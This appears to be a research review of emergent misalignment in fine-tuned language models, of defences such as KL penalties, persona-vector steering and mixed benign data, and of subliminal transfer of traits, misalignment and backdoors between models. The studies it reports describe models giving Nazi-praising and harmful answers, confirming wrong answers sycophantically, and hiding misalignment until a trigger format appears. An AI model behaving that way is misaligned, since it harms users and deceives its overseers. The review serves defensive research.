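In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the assistant did not mention. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the tokens in the two datasets are nearly identical and only the implied intent differs.

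Training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause misalignment.

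Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into separate features, to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. When they added its direction to the original model's activations, the model became misaligned. Subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed the harmful answers. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the effect is probably broad because training lowers the loss faster by adjusting such a direction than by learning the narrow behaviour alone.

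Persona vectors are a simpler way to find these directions. Researchers ask a model the same questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and the other to be helpful. They average the activations over each response and take the mean difference:

$$e^{l}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{l}_{+}(q_i)-h^{l}_{-}(q_i)\big)$$

Here q_i is one of N questions, and h₊ and h₋ are the average activations at layer l under the evil and helpful prompts. Adding the vector to a model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

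Nadaf extracted a small set of persona directions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training, then removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser in one field may be part of the broader trait. If so, methods that suppress the trait will tend to suppress the narrow behaviour too.

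### A penalty computed on the harmful text

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for safeguards that a company selling fine-tuning could apply to its customers' data. One safeguard added a KL penalty to the SFT loss, with the instruction-tuned model as the reference and a weight λ of 0.1. They computed the divergence on the same harmful examples that the model was learning to reproduce.

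The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on four datasets, one of insecure code and one each of subtly harmful answers to legal, medical and security questions. They asked each model eight open-ended questions from the original study, in three formats each. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The researchers also used 30 questions from each training domain to test how well the model had learned the narrow harmful behaviour.

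| Training data | Misaligned on unrelated questions, no penalty | With KL penalty | Misaligned in the training domain, no penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |

The penalty reduced broad misalignment by 90–92% on every dataset. It reduced the trained behaviour by 31% on medical data, 50% on code, and just over 60% on legal and security data. The pattern was similar in a 32-billion-parameter model. On legal data, for example, broad misalignment fell from 40.83% to 5.83% and the trained behaviour from 31.33% to 7.67%.

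Incoherent answers don't explain the fall in broad misalignment. With the penalty, at most 2.25% of the answers to unrelated questions were incoherent, compared with 11–23% without it.

Low divergence on the training text did not guarantee this result. The result may have occurred because the policy starts from the reference model's weights, so limiting a change on one kind of text may also limit it on others.

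The balance between the two effects depends on the penalty weight. The next table shows this for the medical data.

| Penalty weight | Misaligned on unrelated questions | Misaligned in the training domain | Incoherent in the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75% | 51.73% | 32.07% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% | 26.90% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% | 19.97% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% | 3.54% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% | 0.25% |
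| 1.0 | 0.00% | 0.79% | 0.05% |

At a weight of 0.03, broad misalignment fell by about half and the trained behaviour seemed unchanged. On code, the same weight cut broad misalignment from 4.01% to 0.54%, while the trained behaviour fell only from 51.60% to 50.23%.

These figures may understate how much the penalty weakened the trained behaviour, because incoherent answers never count as misaligned and the penalty made answers more coherent. If the percentages are shares of all answers, a penalty weight of 0.03 reduced the misaligned share of coherent answers from 76% to 66% on medical questions and from 22% to 11% on unrelated questions. The penalty therefore weakened the trained behaviour, but proportionally less than it weakened the broad misalignment.

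### New meanings for familiar symbols

To test whether the safeguards would hinder harmless customers, Kaczér and colleagues made arithmetic problems that give familiar symbols new meanings. Tier 0 uses the normal rules. Tier 1 swaps addition and multiplication, so 4 + 2 is 8 and 8 × 2 is 10. By tier 3, all four operators have changed. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Tier | Before training | Ordinary SFT | SFT with KL penalty |
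|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal rules) | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 |

With the penalty, the model's score on every altered tier was exactly the same as before training. The penalty preserved the usual meaning of the plus sign, which the training was meant to change.

The failure is more complete than one would expect from a penalty weight of 0.1. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer under the new rules a probability of one in a million. If the SFT loss and the penalty are on the same scale, their sum is lowest when the fine-tuned model gives that answer a probability of 69% for reverse KL or 91% for forward KL. The penalty may have been stronger in practice, for instance if the software averaged the SFT loss over tokens but summed the divergence. The same weight might therefore have a different effect in other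 training code.

The penalty did no harm on FoQA, a more realistic task. FoQA tests reading in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, by asking the model to find the answer to a question in a passage. The model scored 0% before training, 41.60% after ordinary SFT, and 44.55% after SFT with the penalty. The penalised score comes from one run, but five runs of ordinary SFT had a standard deviation of only 0.71 points, so the gain may be real. Although Faroese was unfamiliar, the passages contained the answers and no familiar word took on a new meaning, so the task probably required less divergence from the reference model than the altered arithmetic did.

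The penalty also slowed learning when a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on school mathematics by reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty, to 87.7% with a penalty weight of 0.1, and to only 78.3% with a weight of 0.3. With a weight of 1.0, it fell to 61.3%.

### Penalising activations and steering during training

A developer might expect a penalty on a model's internal activations to preserve its values better than a penalty on its output probabilities. Kaczér and colleagues tried a method called LDIFS, which adds this term to the loss:

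$$\lambda\,\big\|x_{\pi}-x_{\mathrm{ref}}\big\|_2^2$$

The vector x contains a model's activations at every fifth layer and every token position of the training text. The table compares LDIFS with two other safeguards. In each cell, the first figure is the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions and the second is the rate in the training domain.

| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
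|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDIFS | 3.64% / 52.98% | 26.75% / 22.03% | 20.21% / 51.27% | 24.42% / 17.70% |
| Preventive steering | 0.08% / 51.28% | 1.00% / 3.93% | 0.17% / 29.67% | 1.75% / 6.17% |
| Selected benign examples | 0.30% / 52.80% | 0.79% / 21.73% | 1.48% / 52.35% | 1.26% / 18.23% |

With LDIFS, broad misalignment, the trained behaviour and the scores on altered arithmetic all stayed close to their levels without a safeguard. Penalty weights from 0.01 to 1.0 gave much the same results. The penalty was probably too weak to keep the activations from changing much, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether a stronger one would protect a model's values.

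Penalising movement along a single direction can reduce misalignment with much less loss of task accuracy than a KL penalty. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) penalised only movement along a direction associated with the unwanted trait, and only beyond a small permitted range. In its test with malicious responses, misaligned answers fell from 29.6% to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy on the training task. A KL penalty reduced them to 9.9% with a loss of 8.8 points of task accuracy, and to 3.6% with a loss of 12.3 points. Unlike a KL penalty, the targeted penalty requires developers to know the trait in advance.

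In preventive steering, developers add the evil persona vector to the activations during training, then leave it out when people use the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, explains that the added vector already supplies the trait, so the model does not need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

Steering reduced broad misalignment more than the KL penalty did on all four datasets. It preserved the trained behaviour on the code dataset but reduced it more than the KL penalty did on the other three. On the reinforcement-learning task, steering at the same strength cut accuracy to 38.3%, below the untrained model's 66.3%. This may be because, in reinforcement learning, steering supplies the trait while the model generates its own responses.

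The method in the last row mixed 5% of ordinary instruction data into the training set. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that misaligned models predicted much less accurately than the aligned model did, and left out refusals. Broad misalignment fell to 1.5% or less, while the trained behaviour stayed at about its usual level. On these tests, a model could learn the narrow behaviour without the broad persona, so preventing broad misalignment did not require the KL penalty's effect on the narrow behaviour.

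That success may be partly an illusion. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25.0%. They did not test KL penalties, but these could leave a similar hidden problem, especially when computed on only one kind of text.

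### A penalty on separate examples of good behaviour

Developers can compute the divergence on other text to avoid directly penalising the new task. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and computed the penalty on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. They were testing whether training can confine a behaviour to one context, in this case whether the model would give bad advice on medical questions but behave normally elsewhere.

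Every method they tried traded one goal against the other, but the KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations. Training longer with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further. Azarbal and colleagues note that other researchers had independently found the penalty better than mixed training on the same medical data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) credit Soligo and colleagues with showing that a KL term can produce narrow misalignment without general misalignment.

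Simply adding the 300 examples to the training data slightly worsened general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment but worsened performance on the medical task. One of the researchers explained in a reply to a reader that the responses came from another source and that some were good only compared with a worse alternative. Ordinary training teaches the model to reproduce the flaws in such responses, whereas a KL penalty can preserve the reference model's behaviour even on imperfect text.

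The second experiment concerned sycophancy. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems about the greatest common divisor. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model became better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers. The researchers counted a confirmation as sycophantic only if the model gave the correct answer when asked directly. Sycophancy rose on other mathematical questions and, to a lesser extent, on questions about capital cities and medical advice.

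In the protective examples, the assistant corrects a user's mistake about a capital city. A KL penalty on these examples showed promise, and so did a penalty on changes in the activations at every hidden layer. The second penalty did better than LDIFS, which also penalises activation changes, but the model, text and behaviour all differed. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that points along the gradient for the protective examples, worked best. Results varied widely across six runs, so the order of the methods is uncertain.

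Of the examples tested, only those about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about that topic. A penalty computed on general conversation might therefore do little to preserve a model's view on closing a main street to cars.

In a toy experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to assign colours to points according to a rule that depended on an accompanying word. When they then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding a few examples with random strings quickly restored much of the lost accuracy on other random strings. Words about negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the changed category, were the hardest to protect. The experiment used ordinary training without a KL penalty, but it suggests that behaviour close to the trained change may need the most protection.

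A KL term can also help remove sycophancy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an AI system searched for ways to make a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model less sycophantic. With supervised fine-tuning and freely chosen data, its best method closed 4.5% of the gap to ideal behaviour. Allowing a KL term against a frozen copy of the model raised this to 18.7%. The two models could be given different prompts, as in consistency training, so the term did not have to preserve the original behaviour.

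### Persona drift after harmless training

Harmless training data can change a model's persona. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics and legal reasoning, using six training objectives. They then measured how often the models endorsed statements associated with the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

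Endorsement generally rose as training went on. The increase was clear for SFT and DPO after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, but with a KL penalty, no increase was statistically significant. The penalised models also improved less on their tasks, so they may have been more stable partly because they learned less. ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference loss and has no reference model, showed no significant drift either. Its preference pairs contrasted safe and unsafe responses, which may have limited the drift.

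A steady persona score does not guarantee safe behaviour. After a Llama model was trained on school mathematics with the KL penalty, 11.5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 8.5% after ordinary SFT, averaged over all amounts of training.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics and coding, then measured changes in many more traits, including truthfulness, sycophancy, bias and willingness to accept shutdown. Without a penalty, the average change was 4.68 percentage points in either direction. It fell to 3.80 points at a penalty weight of 0.1 and 2.29 at 0.5.

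Ordinary training had improved some traits and worsened others. The penalty tended to reverse both kinds of change, preserving the reference model's behaviour whether it was good or bad.

### How reliable the misalignment rates are

The large falls on legal, medical and security data are unlikely to be chance, but the exact figures are uncertain. In the main comparison by Kaczér and colleagues, each score for the KL penalty comes from a single training run. Their tables give two figures for broad misalignment on the legal data at a weight of 0.1, 2.21% and 2.96%. They also chose each method's setting after seeing how different settings performed on these tests, so another choice could change the ranking of the methods.

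The result for code is much weaker evidence. Training on secure code also produced misaligned answers, at a rate of 1.34%, compared with 4.01% for insecure code. *Position* (2026) found rates of 5.88% and 4.52% on similar questions after training on harmless data about unusual artistic tastes and toilet humour. A rate of a few per cent may therefore reflect general damage from fine-tuning.

These measurements come from a small set of questions, with answers scored by a language model. When Kaczér and colleagues rechecked some of the results with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, the absolute scores changed but the ranking of the methods was similar. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight harmful behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. In its results, models with nearly the same overall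 misalignment rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. A fall in the overall rate therefore does not show that a KL penalty protects against all eight behaviours equally.

Superficial features of the data can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, mainly because of a difference in response length. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the models became misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

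Larger models may also behave differently. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), only two of twelve open-weight models became misaligned in both of their runs on insecure code, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Kaczér and colleagues tested the penalty on models with at most 32 billion.

### Protected values or slower learning

The penalty reduced broad misalignment more than it reduced the trained behaviour. Slower learning could explain this without any selective protection of the model's values, if the broad change comes later in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models at regular intervals and found that it did come later. In the runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept an average of 93% of the task learning. For GPT-4o, lowering the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of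 the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

Other results suggest a closer link between learning the narrow task and becoming broadly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset. None improved broad alignment while keeping training loss similar or lower. When Paulo and colleagues trained a model on the 20% of the bad-advice data that contributed least to broad misalignment, the rate of the trained behaviour fell from about 95% to just under 80%. They conclude that differences in broad misalignment partly reflect how strongly a model learns the narrow task.

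But the same penalty weight completely blocked learning of the new arithmetic rules and left learning in Faroese intact. The penalty seems to resist a change more the further it moves the model's predictions from the reference, so it protects values when harmful training would require a large move.

The protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that, after a KL penalty has kept misalignment narrow, a little further training without the penalty makes it general again. A company that applied the penalty in one round of fine-tuning would therefore need to keep applying it in later rounds.

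Comparing models that had learned the narrow behaviour equally well would show whether the penalty protects a model's wider behaviour or only slows learning. With the penalty, the medical model gave misaligned answers to 35.77% of questions in its training domain and 1.58% of unrelated ones. Researchers could train the same model without a penalty, stop when it reached the same rate on medical questions, and check that its answers were equally coherent. If about 1.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned at that point, slower learning would be enough to explain the benefit. If the figure were closer to 10%, the penalty would also have protected the model's wider behaviour.

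## Traits transmitted through unrelated text

Kaczér and colleagues computed their KL penalty only on harmful examples, but it also kept most answers to unrelated questions normal. Research on subliminal learning suggests a reason. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait, such as a fondness for owls, from a teacher model by training on number lists or other output that never mentions the trait. A penalty that makes a model imitate its reference may likewise preserve opinions that the penalised text never mentions.

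### Learning to love owls from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on traits through unrelated text. They gave a teacher model, GPT-4.1, a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal or tree, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every response that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the rest. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the study, the student then named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named that animal or tree 12% of the time.

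The researchers also used a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with negative associations from its output. The student still gave harmful answers. In a later experiment in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, a Qwen student trained on a malicious teacher's numbers gave misaligned answers 29.6% of the time. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that unrelated data can also transmit backdoors and a newly learned skill, although the student was worse at the skill than its teacher.

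Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number lists, which the researchers filtered and cut to 10,000. The effect was large in Qwen, smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. It also varied by trait. After training on numbers from a teacher biased toward Donald Trump, Qwen named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But numbers from teachers biased toward elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's lists from the control lists.

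### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a small step towards a teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher's own objective. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, θ₀. The teacher takes a small step that lowers its training loss L_T, for example by making it more likely to name owls:

$$\theta_T=\theta_0+\varepsilon d,\qquad d=-\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$$

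This step also changes the teacher's outputs on other text. If the matrix J records how each output score responds to each parameter, the scores on a given text change by about εJd. The student now takes one gradient step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its scores and the teacher's on that text:

$$\Delta\theta_S\approx\eta\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[J^\top J\,d\big]$$

To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two together:

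$$d\cdot\Delta\theta_S\approx\eta\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|Jd\|^2\ \ge\ 0$$

The result is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The student's step changes the teacher's loss by about −d·Δθ_S, so the loss falls or, to this approximation, stays the same. The argument holds whatever the text is about. The usual language-model loss adds a matrix between Jᵀ and J, but that matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the result still can't be negative.

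A model with two parameters, u and v, both starting at zero, shows how this works. The model's score for owls is u + v, and its score for the digit 7 is u. The teacher raises both parameters to 0.1, which gives owls a score of 0.2. A student that matches only the digit score raises u to 0.1 and leaves v at zero, which gives owls a score of 0.1, half the teacher's. If the student had different starting weights, its digit score might be −u instead. Matching the teacher's digit score would then lower u to −0.1, and the student's score for owls would fall to −0.1.

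The theorem covers one small step, whereas the experiments use hundreds or thousands. It also doesn't establish how much of the trait a student will acquire. If the teacher's step doesn't change its predictions for the chosen text, the student learns nothing from that text.

### Nearly the same starting weights

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common, using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. A student passed their test if its probability of naming the target animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student came from the same finished model, 97% of students passed, and among those that passed the median gain over a matched control was 35.3 percentage points. When they had the same initial weights but had seen their pretraining data in different orders, 47% passed, with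 a median gain of 6.0 points. When both the initial weights and the order differed, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

Sharing a starting point with the teacher therefore greatly helps a student trained on number lists pick up the teacher's traits, but it is not strictly necessary. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty normally meets this condition fully, because it usually starts from the reference model.

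### What carries the trait

Most tokens in a number list are the same whatever the teacher's favourite animal. For example, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher might both continue a list with 412 and 533, but then the first might write 654 and the second 781. Schrodi and colleagues used the term "divergence tokens" for tokens at positions where teachers with different biases would choose differently. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that ignoring these tokens during training stopped the trait from being transmitted. A trait can therefore depend on a small share of tokens, as accuracy in mathematics did in the token-swapping experiments.

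Number frequencies matter too, at least in some models. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the training data with a random one, preserving only how often the biased teacher began a list with each number. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models found that shuffling the numbers across responses removed most of the transfer.

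In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the system prompt shifted the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, with the system prompt still in place, almost none of the trait reached the student. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. They suggest that transfer between different models is weak because each model represents concepts differently.

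Accidental links between parameters probably contribute as well. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports stronger transfer after the researchers added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and student. The noise has no meaning, but it gives the two models more shared quirks.

### When transmission fails

Changing the prompt can hide a trait that the student has learned. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen, using its default system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. In one configuration, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the same system prompt, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

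Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer weakened when the student's prompts were paraphrases of those the teacher had answered. But a biased teacher can also transmit its trait by writing paraphrases. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, asked animal-loving teachers to reword sentences on other subjects without changing their meaning, and discarded any paraphrase that a second model judged unfaithful. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was 18.1 points when the sentences instead insulted dolphins. The effect was also clear for eagles, but small for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls. For dolphins and eagles, then, the teacher's choice of wording alone changed the student's preference, even when the sentences insulted the animal.

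### An inference about KL penalties

A KL penalty also trains one model to match another with the same starting weights, so it may restrain behaviour unrelated to the penalised text. This is an inference, because the theorem concerns a student learning from a teacher, while a penalty acts alongside a separate training loss.

Suppose a small step of fine-tuning moves the policy from its reference by εd, where d is the direction that lowers the new training loss. By the same calculation as before, the inner product of d and a gradient step on the penalty is zero or negative, whatever text the penalty is computed on. The penalty therefore tends to undo progress on the new objective. If fine-tuning taught a model to oppose closing the main street to cars, a penalty computed on cake recipes would tend to weaken that opposition.

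The penalty can also introduce changes that fine-tuning alone did not. In the two-parameter model, suppose a third score equals v − u. Fine-tuning that raises both parameters to 0.1 leaves this score at zero. A penalty on the digit score then pulls u back to zero and leaves v at 0.1, so the third score rises to 0.1. The penalty should protect an opinion better when the same parameters control both the opinion and the predictions on the penalised text.

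If the inference is right, a penalty on unrelated text should reduce unwanted changes in behaviour but also slow the intended learning. The penalty should work best on text where the fine-tuned model and its reference make clearly different predictions, because the pull towards the reference grows with that difference.

### Tests with a penalty

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, trained students on a biased teacher's output with a per-token KL penalty that compared each student with its original model on that same output. The penalty's weight was 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then fell steadily to zero. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, training on number lists raised the probability of naming the target animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 points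 with it.

The researchers also had biased teachers write solutions to school mathematics problems. Without the penalty, the animal's probability rose by an average of 3.3 points and mathematical accuracy improved by 23.0 points. With the penalty, the increases were 0.9 and 22.2 points. The penalty had little effect on learning overall, though it reduced Llama's gain by 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the prompts was less reliable and often left the trait in place.

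These results fit the prediction, since the penalised text never mentioned the animals. But the trait also came from that text, so a penalty that stops the student from copying the teacher's unusual numbers blocks the trait at its source. This is easier than keeping an opinion from changing when a model is trained on something else.

Yanagisawa and colleagues could not test misalignment because their students did not reliably acquire it. The student in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* did acquire misalignment from number lists, and most of it disappeared when the researchers penalised movement along the trait's direction. That penalty targets one known trait, so the result is only indirect evidence about KL penalties.

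### Tests with a misaligned or aligned teacher

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the text from the model that students learn to match. They trained teachers on harmful responses to make them misaligned, then had students with the original weights learn from these teachers on harmless prompts. The table gives the average share of misaligned answers from Llama 3.1 8B to test questions about medicine and sport. The original model's rate was 6.7%, and the teachers' was 83.3%.

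| How the student learned | Varied everyday requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's responses | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Reverse KL on the student's own responses | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Forward KL on the teacher's responses | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The reverse KL method uses the same calculation as the usual RLHF penalty, but with a misaligned model as the reference. It made the student misaligned even though the student wrote all the training text. In a separate test on Qwen, filtering out the student's misaligned responses during training did not reduce the effect. Mathematics problems transmitted much less misalignment than everyday requests, even though there were about six times as many of them. So a penalty computed on mathematics would probably protect a model's advice only weakly.

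Askin and colleagues then reversed the experiment, giving misaligned students an aligned teacher. Training the students to match this teacher on everyday requests brought misalignment close to its original level with all three methods. Matching the teacher could also restore alignment when the training text was the harmful material that had caused the misalignment, a setup that closely resembles the penalty Kaczér and colleagues tested. Alignment may be easy to restore, though, because ordinary SFT on good responses from almost any single topic and task also removed most of the misalignment.

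Varied text seems to transmit traits better. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that random numbers and gibberish transmitted a bias better than text confined to medicine. A developer who wants a penalty to protect many of a model's opinions might therefore do better with varied text than with a large collection on one subject.

How the software computes the divergence could matter too. Tang and colleagues trained students to match a bear-loving teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, on text screened to remove animal words. Even when the next word is "the", this comparison includes the probability of "bear". When students matched only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, leaving out animal names greatly reduced the transfer, although some remained between copies of the same model. A penalty over the full vocabulary may therefore protect some opinions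 directly, through words that never appear in the text. An estimate from sampled tokens doesn't include this comparison, but Askin and colleagues found, using reverse KL, that sampled tokens can still transmit a trait.

### Constraints that strengthen transmission

Some ways of keeping a model near its starting point make subliminal learning stronger. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which limits each weight matrix to a low-rank change. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, while a student with the most restrictive form of LoRA named them 87% of the time. Penalties on the size of parameter changes also strengthened transfer in LoRA students, and so did more training data. With 500,000 lists, even full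 fine-tuning transmitted the trait strongly.

Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints favour simple solutions. A student with enough freedom can memorise the lists one by one, while a constrained student may fit them more easily by adopting the teacher's preference. This need not contradict the results of Yanagisawa and colleagues, because the two kinds of penalty restrict different things. A penalty on parameter changes still lets the student copy the teacher's numbers if it can find a small change that does so, whereas a KL penalty on the number lists directly discourages copying.

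Feng and colleagues' experiment with DPO is harder to reconcile with the inference. They selected preference pairs where a system prompt about loving owls most increased a model's preference for the chosen response, then trained students on those pairs. Raising β, which should keep a student closer to its reference, strengthened the preference for owls. Students barely acquired it at β = 0.02, and it was stronger at 0.16 than at 0.04. But in DPO, β also determines how far the model must separate two responses before a pair stops influencing it, so a low β may encourage memorisation. Feng and colleagues reported each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, whereas Yanagisawa and colleagues used the same rate with and without the penalty. The DPO result therefore shows how strong the transfer can become at each β, and a developer who raised β without retuning the learning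 rate might see a different effect.

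## Internal representations before and after preference tuning

A model that starts naming owls after training on number lists has changed internally, but its answers do not show how. Training may change the information a network computes as it reads a prompt, or only how later layers turn that information into an answer. Comparisons of models before and after preference tuning mostly find that the answers change while the internal information stays largely intact. A KL penalty does not guarantee that this information is preserved, because two models can produce nearly the same outputs from very different activations.

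### Probes, steering and their limits

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Given the activation vector h at one layer and token, a linear probe computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

and training adjusts w and b until p predicts a label. To look for a stance on closing the main street, researchers could record activations while the model reads arguments for and against the closure, then check whether a probe can tell new arguments apart.

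Like a persona vector, the vector w also defines a direction in activation space. Researchers can steer the model by adding such a direction to its activations, or ablate the direction by removing the part of the activations that lies along it.

A successful probe shows that information is present, not that it affects the model's answers. A probe for stances might detect only the word "congestion" if that word is more common in arguments for closing the street. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) compared its probe for political parties with a probe trained on shuffled labels and with random directions, and both performed near chance. These controls rule out a spurious signal, but they don't show whether the party information affects what the model writes.

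A model can represent information that has little effect on its answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in the wrong order. Post-training made the answers worse by an average of 0.34 on d′, a scale where zero means no ability to tell the classes apart. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, probes were at or near perfect accuracy in every model. Several base models answered poorly on this task, and post-training corrected them.

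Steering is a stronger test because it changes the activations and measures the effect. But a large added vector can push a network into states it would never reach on its own, so a direction that controls an answer under steering may not do so normally.

Researchers also need to run the same probe on the model before tuning. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), probes on pretrained models could already predict which of two responses people preferred. Accuracy depended mainly on the dataset. It was about 75–80% on one and 58–62% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where human annotators agree only about 63% of the time. Finding this information in a preference-tuned model would therefore not show that tuning put it there.

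### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced what DPO did to toxic text in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Each of its 24 layers contains a block of 4,096 neurons, which adds the following to the activations x:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i g(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

The key vector k_i determines which inputs activate neuron i, and the value vector v_i is what the neuron adds when it is active. The function g is close to zero for negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones.

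The researchers trained a probe to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic with 94% accuracy. They then searched the network for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors raised the probability of swear words and insults. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.453 out of 1. Subtracting one of the vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the score to 0.305.

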